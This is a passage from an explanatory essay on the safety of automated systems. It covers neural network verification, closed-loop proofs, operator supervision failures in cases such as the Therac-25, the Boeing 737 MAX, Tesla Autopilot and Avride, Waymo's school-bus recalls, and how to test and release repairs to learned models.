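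An annual competition now compares verification tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered, with 25 sets of problems. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 11 teams entered the next year, and there were 30 sets with 3,618 individual problems. The networks in 2026 ranged from about a hundred parameters, or trained numbers, to 138 million. Some examples are:

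| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone settles into a stable state |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Estimators of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays in the expected range, or moves in the right direction |
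| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if between one and all 150,528 colour values change slightly |

The organisers set these problems, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. ACAS Xu and VGG-16 appeared in both years.

Networks are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because some requirements are hard to state precisely. The inputs to ACAS Xu have names and units, so an engineer can write a requirement about an aircraft straight ahead, but nobody can write a formula for all the images that contain a pedestrian. For the image problems, verification tools therefore check whether an answer stays the same when a known picture changes slightly, which is useful to know but far from a guarantee that the network detects people.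 A stable answer can also be wrong. The vision transformers, which their developers made unusually shallow and narrow so that tools could analyse them, correctly label only about 60 percent of unaltered pictures.

A second network that generates images can stand in for the missing formula. In one problem based on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the generator produces the camera view from four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then work with these four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and can prove statements about positions on the taxiway. The proof holds only for images the generator can produce, so testing is still needed to check whether a real camera produces such images, for example on a wet evening.

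The verifiers are also complicated programs and can be wrong. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof is harder to expose. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round, so a result very close to a limit may differ between the proof and the machine. Both the Yakima counter and the number conversion on Ariane 5 failed because a computer's numbers differ from those of ordinary arithmetic.

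### A proof about the network and a proof about the car

All the ACAS Xu requirements above concern the network's output at one moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of outputs, how quickly the aircraft turns, and what the other pilot does. Kaulen and colleagues call a proof about a network's outputs open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification covers the network together with the machine it controls.

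A car can crash even if an open-loop proof about its controller is correct. Suppose an engineer proves that a network commands full braking whenever an obstacle is 43 metres away or less. At 20 m/s on a dry road, with the delay and braking strength used earlier for the braking guard, the car stops just in time. On a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s², so it hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h, even though the network commands full braking as proved.

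A closed-loop proof covers the car's possible states over time. The verifier might start with every combination of a distance between 48 and 50 metres and a speed between 19 and 20 m/s. It computes which commands the network could give in these states, perhaps braking at between 5 and 6 m/s². It then uses the laws of motion to compute every state the car could be in a tenth of a second later, with distances from 46.0 to 48.1 metres and speeds from 18.4 to 19.5 m/s. It repeats this until the car stops. If none of the ranges includes a distance of zero, no collision is possible in the model.

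The ranges widen at each step because the simple calculation allows combinations of values that cannot occur. In this example, the width of the speed range grows from 1 to 1.1 m/s in one step and would reach about 4 m/s after 30 steps. Eventually the ranges may include a collision that could never happen, and the proof fails even though the car is safe. Better tools slow this growth by using more flexible shapes than simple ranges.

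The method has worked for small controllers. Zheng and colleagues cite an emergency braking system with a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning, which researchers verified together with a model of the car. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers problems of this kind. But the result depends on how accurately the model describes the machine. In the drone problem from the 2026 competition, a small network models the drone's motion, so a proof of stability applies to a drone that moves exactly as that network predicts.

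### Verifying what surrounds a foundation model

OpenVLA, the robot model described earlier, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, a way to use foundation models (large general-purpose models) such as OpenVLA without verifying them. It applies proof mainly to the parts of the system around the model that are simple enough to specify.

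The foundation model only helps to build an explicit list of the objects in the scene, and conventional software plans the movement from that list. Engineers then verify that each component meets its written contract, that components use the same meanings and units for the data they exchange, and that nothing important is lost when software converts one description into another. They test for cases that break these assumptions and use the results to help set alarm thresholds. During operation, a Simplex guard supervises the system.

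Some of these checks are easy. A program can try all 256 steps that OpenVLA can output for each dimension of movement and confirm that none exceeds the robot's limits. The result does not depend on how the model selects a step, so it still holds after a developer retrains the model.

Specification is harder. Zheng and colleagues note that a phrase such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until somebody states the circumstances, the exceptions and the acceptable uncertainty. They propose using language models to draft formal requirements from regulations and accident reports, and independent tools to check the drafts. These tools can find a contradiction or a missing unit, but they cannot check whether a consistent requirement is the one people wanted. This is a serious limitation if Leveson is right that most software accidents come from flawed requirements.

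The other open problem is that the abstraction may be wrong. If the model leaves a pedestrian off the list of objects, the car can hit them even if the planner works correctly. Zheng and colleagues want each entry to include its uncertainty and the evidence behind it, but a missing pedestrian has no entry. They accept that engineers will have to rely on testing where nobody can prove that the list matches the world. They hope that a retrained component will need only local checks if it still meets its contract. But if the contract allows at most one missed pedestrian in 10,000, the 3/n rule means that checking it takes about 30,000 new examples without a miss after every update.

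## Relying on operators to catch the machine's errors

When analysis and testing miss a fault, the person at the controls may still notice it in time. The Therac-25's operators had little chance of noticing because their console gave them almost no information about what the beam was doing, and the machine stopped so often that they had grown used to carrying on.

### The Therac-25 console

Before each treatment, the operator set the size of the radiation field and the angle of the machine by hand in the treatment room. In the original design, the operator then typed the same values, along with the prescription, at a terminal outside, and the computer allowed treatment only if the two sets matched. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, operators complained that this took too long. Before the first installation, AECL changed the software so that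 pressing the return key copied the values from the treatment room. Copied values always matched, which made the comparison much less useful. The change also sped up data entry, and at Tyler that speed triggered the fault.

When the machine detected an error, it stopped in one of two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. The overdoses produced a "treatment pause", after which the operator could resume just by pressing the "P" key, for "proceed", up to five times before the machine forced a reset.

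| On the console | What it meant |
|---|---|
| "Malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64 | The number of a signal channel; the operator's manual did not mention the codes |
| "Malfunction 54", described on a sheet attached to the machine as "dose input 2" | The dose was either too high or too low |
| "Treatment pause" | A low-priority problem |
| 6 units delivered out of 202 | The ion chamber was saturated, which the software did not report |

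Malfunction 54 could mean either an underdose, which calls for more radiation, or an overdose, which calls for none, so operators could not use it to decide what to do. The dose display appeared to resolve the ambiguity, but it wrongly showed an underdose.

During the first accident at Tyler, the operator could rely only on the console for information, because the patient was in a shielded room, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Three weeks later the intercom worked. When Malfunction 54 appeared again, she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and she ran into the room instead of pressing the key to proceed. She also knew what had happened to the first patient, which may partly explain her response. By the time she reacted, the single exposure had delivered a fatal dose.

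### How harmless warnings teach people to proceed

The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. They were common, most had nothing to do with patient safety, and a technician or the physicist would get the machine running again. Her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

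Suppose a machine pauses ten times every working day. In two years its operator sees about 5,000 pauses, and if all of them are harmless, the 3/n rule puts the risk that the next one is dangerous below 0.06 percent. Pressing the key to continue is reasonable given that experience, but it is still too risky when the rare exception kills someone. The clinic did not have time to check every pause, since 40 checks at five minutes each would take more than three hours. The machine had to produce fewer meaningless pauses or make the dangerous ones look different, because telling operators to be more careful would not have solved the problem.

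In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make every dose-rate malfunction cause a suspend, which would have removed the option of pressing "P" to retry. Leveson and Turner report that AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three. This made no difference at Tyler, where a single retry exposed the first patient a second time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's written safety assessment for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would catch the software's errors. The plane had larger engines than earlier versions, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. It acted when a single sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots could stop it with switches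 on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists "faulty assumptions about pilot response times" among the causes.

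According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing expected pilots to readily recognise an unwanted MCAS command, act at once, and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore classed the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which determined how strict the safety requirements were.

Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, that reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of an imminent stall, and triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to deal with several problems at once, with no indication of which to address first, while the simulator pilots had only one to recognise.

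According to CBS News's summary of the committee's report, Boeing assumed that a pilot could respond in about four seconds, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, about the test. One pilot's slow response does not establish a typical time, but it was a good reason to test more pilots. A passage of the committee's report quoted by Business Jet Traveler attributes the four-second assumption to federal guidelines and acknowledges that Boeing had no duty to disclose the test.

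The first automatic nose-down movements on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds. A pilot who responded in four seconds would have interrupted the movement less than halfway through, while one who took more than ten would have had to recover from the full movement.

Recognising the problem was not always enough. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor and apparently used them, but the nose was already trimmed down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorded data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact and that MCAS then trimmed the nose down again.

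In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the power of MCAS over the stabilizer as separate safety issues. Boeing agreed to use two sensors and recommended simulator training, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*. The second sensor makes a false activation less likely, so safety depends less on how quickly a pilot reacts.

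### Experiments on supervising automation

Psychologists use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of automation that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied it with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. In one experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than the others. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the system, and they did it well. This suggests that people neglect a steady system mainly because they have other work to do, as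 most operators do.

Drivers can also fail to act while watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track study of 106 drivers in cars with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some drivers about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

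A driver who has stopped monitoring also needs time to recover situation awareness, an understanding of what is nearby and what is about to happen. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. Transitions took from about 2 to about 26 seconds, and drivers reading a newspaper took longer and varied more. People hurry more in an emergency, so these times are not estimates of emergency reactions. The range still shows why an average is a poor basis for design, since half of all drivers may need longer.

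Better automation can make supervision worse, and a simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. If the software makes f dangerous errors per mile and the supervisor catches a share c of them, the accident rate is

f × (1 − c).

If driving software makes one error every 1,000 miles and a supervisor catches 99 percent of the errors, there is an accident every 100,000 miles. If the software becomes ten times better but the supervisor, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 90 percent, the accident rate stays the same. If the supervisor catches only 80 percent, the better software has twice as many accidents as the original. These percentages are invented, and the share of errors that supervisors catch is hard to measure on real roads.

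### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means it steers and controls speed but the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. The agency set aside 377 of them because the facts were unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

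For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

At 70 mph a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds. A driver who took two seconds to get the brakes working and then slowed at 6 m/s² would stop in about 144 metres, which means many of these crashes were avoidable. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 incidents with braking data, drivers who had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

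In another 111 crashes, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to cancel the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. In the group that NHTSA analysed in most detail, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within five seconds. NHTSA noted that Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched its own steering off, while competing systems let the driver adjust the wheel and then resumed steering. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

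This evidence shows that Tesla's way of checking attention let many inattentive drivers keep using Autopilot. Because it comes from crashes, it cannot show how often Autopilot users are inattentive or whether they crash more than other drivers.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turn on the automatic steering, and suspended its use for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention, according to the recall notice quoted by Teslarati. Four months later the regulator, NHTSA, opened a new inquiry after 20 crashes and preliminary tests of updated cars raised concerns, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By January 2026, 98.8 percent of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*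 (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

The problem persisted into late 2026. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving", a more capable system that still needs supervision. The news agency Xinhua reported that the regulator was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 driver-assistance crashes that Tesla reported for July 2026, up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes killed seven people in total. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths in November.

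Manufacturers must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whoever caused the crash. The monthly counts also do not account for how many miles people drove with the systems on, so the rise does not prove that the systems became more dangerous.

### Avride's safety operators

Supervision can also fail for reasons other than inattention. Avride, a robotaxi company, had a trained operator supervising from the driver's seat of every car. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the company after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin (*Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026). The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects. One person reported a minor injury. According to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*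 (2026), only one crash report mentioned an operator trying to intervene.

Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. Its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), reports 21 incidents, up from the regulator's count of 16, and states that sudden sideways movements could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene". A car drifting sideways at one metre per second will hit a vehicle one metre away in a second. Uber's operator had about that long at Tempe, and even a perfectly attentive person might not manage to intervene in that time.

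The two cases need different remedies. Many of the Tesla drivers had enough time to react but were not paying attention, so better attention monitoring could have helped them. It would do little to help an Avride operator who was already watching when the car swerved. The other Avride crashes, such as those with stationary objects, may have given operators more time, but the published documents do not include the timing.

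### Designs that ask less of the operator

Attention monitoring helps, but it has limits. Steering-wheel sensors can detect a driver's hands, and cameras can detect where the driver is looking, but neither can detect whether the driver understands the situation. In the test-track experiment, drivers kept their eyes on the road and some still crashed. Drivers also adapt to warnings. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. They quickly learned to respond before the warnings escalated, which suggests they were learning the system's timing as much as watching the road.

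Alarms are more useful if they identify the problem and the most urgent action. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended cockpit tools that do this when several alerts occur together. It cited the 2009 loss of an Air France A330, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew realize that the speed probes were blocked. This evidence comes mainly from accidents in which the alarms did not diagnose the problem well, and it is less clear how much a better display would have changed the outcome. On the Therac-25, a saturated ion chamber should have triggered the message "dose unknown, do not continue" and disabled the "P" key.

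Designers can also make the machine safe when nobody responds. If some drivers need 20 seconds to take over, a car that waits only ten must be able to stop safely by itself. Tesla's Cybercab needs this ability because it has no steering wheel or pedals, so even an attentive passenger cannot take over by steering or braking. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that commercial service began in Austin on 3 September 2026 and opens an examination of how Tesla certified the car.

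Blocking the unsafe action is usually the most dependable approach. Avride's main remedy limits sideways movements and prevents lane changes when the software detects a conflict. A later update warns the operator of a possible collision. That order makes sense because a warning half a second before impact does little good on its own. Avride concluded from its own review that the limits had solved the problem, but it finished installing them only in late April, so there was little independent evidence that they worked by the time of the recall. If the car does not detect the other vehicle, the operator is again the last protection.

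### Accidents that people prevent

Such cases do not show that human supervisors are useless, because investigators selected the Avride crashes for being crashes. The same 16 crashes, each with an operator in the driver's seat, could have come from 1,600 dangerous software errors if operators had caught 99 percent of them, or from 16 errors if they had caught none. Avride also reviewed near misses and operator takeovers, which could help distinguish these possibilities, but its recall filing includes no numbers for them.

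A different crew saved the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the accident. They faced the same false sensor reading, shaking control column and repeated MCAS commands. The captain disconnected the stabilizer's motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed the aircraft manually for the rest of the flight and landed safely. If the next flight had not crashed, few people outside the airline would have heard about this recovery.

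Before a company removes its safety operators, it should count their interventions and replay each one in simulation without the operator. Some interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary, and for others the simulator will predict the wrong outcome. The rest prevented crashes that the software would have to avoid by itself.

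## Correcting a fault after an accident

AECL repaired the Therac-25 after each accident it thought it could explain. The hazard was a high-current beam with the turntable in the wrong position, and each early repair removed one possible cause but left others.

### The Therac-25 repairs

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL's engineers wired the suspected switch failure into a machine to test its effects. Leveson and Turner report that this exposed two weaknesses. One wrong bit in the switch code could make the turntable's position ambiguous, and the plunger that locked the turntable could extend when the turntable was far out of place. AECL corrected both, although its tests of the switch itself were "inconclusive".

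These repairs were useful, but nobody had confirmed the cause they were meant to fix. While the engineers worked, AECL had told hospitals to check the turntable's position by eye before each treatment. The check was slow and depended on the operator, but it could catch a misplaced turntable whatever the cause. AECL withdrew this broader precaution once the switches were modified. At Yakima in January 1987, the beam came on with the turntable in the field-light position, which a visual check just before treatment might have revealed.

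After the second Tyler overdose, AECL knew which keystrokes set off the fault. On 15 April 1986 it sent hospitals a letter telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove the key's cap and tape its contacts open. An operator who mistyped then had to reset the machine and enter the whole prescription again. This was a quick and sensible emergency measure, but the FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and asked for a corrective action plan.

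| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June 1986 | AECL submits its first plan |
| 23 July and 30 October | The FDA asks for more information |
| 12 November | First revision |
| 22 December | Second revision |
| 17 January 1987 | A different fault overdoses a patient at Yakima |
| 5 March | Third revision |
| 1 May | Fourth revision |
| 26 May | The FDA approves the plan, subject to final tests and a safety analysis |
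| 21 July | Fifth and final revision |

In September 1986 AECL told the FDA that its plan "virtually eliminates the possibility of lethal doses as delivered in the Tyler incident". The claim may have been true, but it did not cover the unexplained accidents of 1985. At least one of these, at Hamilton, suggested a different fault, because the console there had shown no dose, while the Tyler console showed a small one.

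AECL mistakenly treated the latest known cause as the only one. This mistake is easy to make because engineers find a fault they can reproduce at will much more convincing than an old accident they never explained. An FDA reviewer avoided it in a memo quoted by Leveson and Turner. The reviewer expected the plan to correct the Tyler deficiencies but could not express confidence in the safety of the entire system. The much broader final plan corrected both known faults, made more than 20 other software changes, and included the independent hardware described earlier.

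### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when it flashes its red lights and swings out a stop arm from its side to signal that children are getting on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened already.

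Austin's school district later documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation:

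1. The cars already had features that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

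A feature that had caused no known problems became dangerous when Waymo changed a different part of the software. The filing does not state whether the changed part was a learned component.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The correction reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after the repair was complete. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

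The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA asked whether the company had done so (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service at those times because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Like AECL's visual check, the suspension would have taken time and money but would have worked whatever the cause of the fault.

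### The incidents after the fix

Austin's count had risen to 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated one of the new incidents in detail and published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

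On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent, an employee who can advise it: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

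The November software change addressed a car's own decision to clear the way, so it would not have corrected a wrong answer from the remote assistant in Michigan. As at Yakima, the same hazard arose in a new way. Remote assistance was meant to resolve the car's uncertainty, but it also allowed a single human error to override a correct stop. The drivers of five other vehicles at the scene also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

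On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA is using the query to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query is not a finding that the vehicles have a defect or that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

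Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Nearly a year then passed before the query, and the fleet grew. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if the rate per mile had dropped sharply. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. Austin's figures suggest a modest fall at first, from 19 violations in about three months of term to five in the next seven weeks, which included the winter holiday. Waymo's reply counts citations, but many violations never lead to one, including the first event that Waymo traced to the August release.

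Even so, the later incidents are strong evidence that the November change did not remove every cause. Koopman also concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully addressed the problem. A similar failure led to another recall in November 2026, when Waymo's cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers reports. Nobody has shown that the two problems share a cause, but in both the car stopped correctly and then moved too soon.

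A repair aimed at the hazard would keep the car stationary until the bus's arm was in and its lights were off, whether the command to move came from the planner or a remote agent. This would have covered both the August fault and the January incident. It would still depend on the perception system recognising the arm and lights, and a bus parked with its arm left out would hold up the car until somebody with better information could release it.

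### Why a learned model has no line to correct

A programmer could repair the Yakima counter by changing one instruction, and a reviewer could work out on paper what the change would do. A learned model has no single instruction to correct, because the numbers that determine its response to one input also affect its responses to others.

A tiny invented model shows the difficulty. It decides whether to stop for a vehicle from two measurements, the strength of any flashing red light, r, and how closely the vehicle's shape and colour match a school bus, b. It stops the car if

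s = 1.5r + 0.3b

is greater than 1. A school bus whose lights are partly hidden has r = 0.4 and b = 1, so s = 0.9 and the car wrongly drives on. Training raises each weight in proportion to the measurement it multiplies, here by 0.2 times that measurement, which gives

s = 1.58r + 0.5b.

The bus now scores 1.13, so the car stops. But the same change raises the score of a yellow truck with a reddish hazard light (r = 0.35, b = 1) from 0.83 to 1.05. The car used to pass this truck correctly and now stops behind it, even though no one edited anything about trucks. In a real network, millions of weights change at once, and nobody can trace the side effects by hand.

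An improvement in average accuracy can hide regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Suppose that retraining corrects 300 of 10,000 test scenes and breaks 200 others. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, and a report that gives only the average omits the 200 new failures. If those failures include most of the scenes with a child behind a parked car, the new version is worse in the scenes where errors do the most harm.

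In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether a number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, though the newer version did better on questions that required several steps of research. OpenAI did not publish what it had changed, so the cause could have been something other than retraining. The school bus fault occurred in a physical machine, and Waymo states that it appeared only with the August release. The 12 citations came between 25 September and 14 November.

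### Testing and releasing a repair

Regression tests rerun the tests that earlier versions passed and compare the results case by case. In 1986 the FDA asked AECL to analyze how its corrected software would affect other functions, but the company had not supplied the analysis by October, according to an internal memo from that month. For a learned component, the tests should include the whole machine. Waymo's new prediction method may well have predicted the behavior of other road users better than the old one, but the fault appeared only when its output reached the feature that clears the way for buses.

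Engineers also need a held-out set, which consists of examples of the original failure that they don't use in training. If they retrain on every recorded school bus incident and test on the same recordings, a good result may mean only that the model has memorised them. They should keep all the frames from one incident in the same set, because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. With 19 incidents, they might train on 12 and hold out seven. But by the formula used earlier for failure-free tests, a model that failed a third of the time would still pass all seven about 6 percent of the time. Simulated variations can add cases, though the usual doubts about simulators apply.

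Staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. The company installs the new version on a few machines, watches them, and then extends it to more. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and a new version has a fault that appears once every 100,000 miles. A full release would produce about 40 incidents in the first week. A release to 5 percent of the cars would produce about two, and engineers would have an 86 percent chance of seeing at least one.

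The method is much less likely to catch rare faults. If a fault appears once every ten million miles, that 5 percent of the fleet would take about a year to encounter it once. The first machines to be updated must also encounter the conditions that trigger the fault, and a trial in July would encounter few school buses. Waymo's August release dates from the 20th and reached most of its fleet only in mid-September. The first known event came on 22 September. Any checks Waymo made in the intervening weeks did not reveal the fault.

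When an update repairs a fault, releasing it in stages leaves some machines running with the fault. At least one of the 12 citations came on 14 November, nine days after the school bus correction began to go out. A company can reduce this risk by restricting the machines until they are repaired, as Austin had requested.

To be able to undo an update, engineers keep the previous version ready to reinstall, which is usually called a rollback. This takes preparation, because maps, data formats or other components may have changed along with the model. A rollback also brings back every fault the update had corrected. If an update that corrects how a car responds to school buses also makes it fail to detect cyclists, neither version is safe, and the engineers may have to take the cars out of service.

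### Predetermined change control plans

Medical device makers in the United States normally need a new FDA review before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits a machine that changes every few years, but it discourages makers from retraining a model when better data arrive. Since December 2022 US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then release the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI, issued in final form in December 2024, asks for three parts:

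| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer specifies in advance |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, whether it is automatic or manual, and whether it applies to all devices or only to some sites |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will gather and separate data, retrain, test against fixed criteria, release the update and inform users |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls those risks |

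For example, the maker of a model that outlines organs before radiotherapy might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol could require the retrained model to match doctors' outlines at least as well as before, for every organ and on every older scanner. If the match got worse for the spinal cord, the maker could not release the retrained model, even if the average match improved.

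Choosing the test in advance removes the temptation to pick a lenient one after seeing the results. It also makes regression testing a condition of the update. But the plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and a repair after an accident usually deals with something nobody foresaw. AECL could not have described the correction of the Tyler fault in 1983 without already knowing about the fault. Such a repair may therefore still need a new review at a time when the maker is in a hurry.

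The FDA also approves the method rather than each result, so the manufacturer judges whether its own new version has passed. That judgement can become less reliable when the manufacturer tests repeatedly on the same data. If an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and the manufacturer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A careful protocol limits how often developers may reuse the data, but it cannot include a criterion that nobody thought of, such as how a better predictor will affect a rule about buses.

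### One update for a whole fleet

More than a year after the Tyler accidents, AECL was still revising its plan for 11 machines. Waymo corrected the school bus fault in more than 3,000 cars within eight weeks of the first known event. A human driver ticketed for passing a school bus may learn from it, but other drivers do not. A company can apply what it learns from one car to its whole fleet, almost overnight if it chooses, and this safety advantage grows with the size of the fleet.

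The same connection had also spread the fault. Before the August release, Waymo knew of no car that had moved off because it calculated that it was blocking a school bus. A few weeks later, every driverless car with that software could do so, whereas human drivers do not all develop the same bad habit at once.

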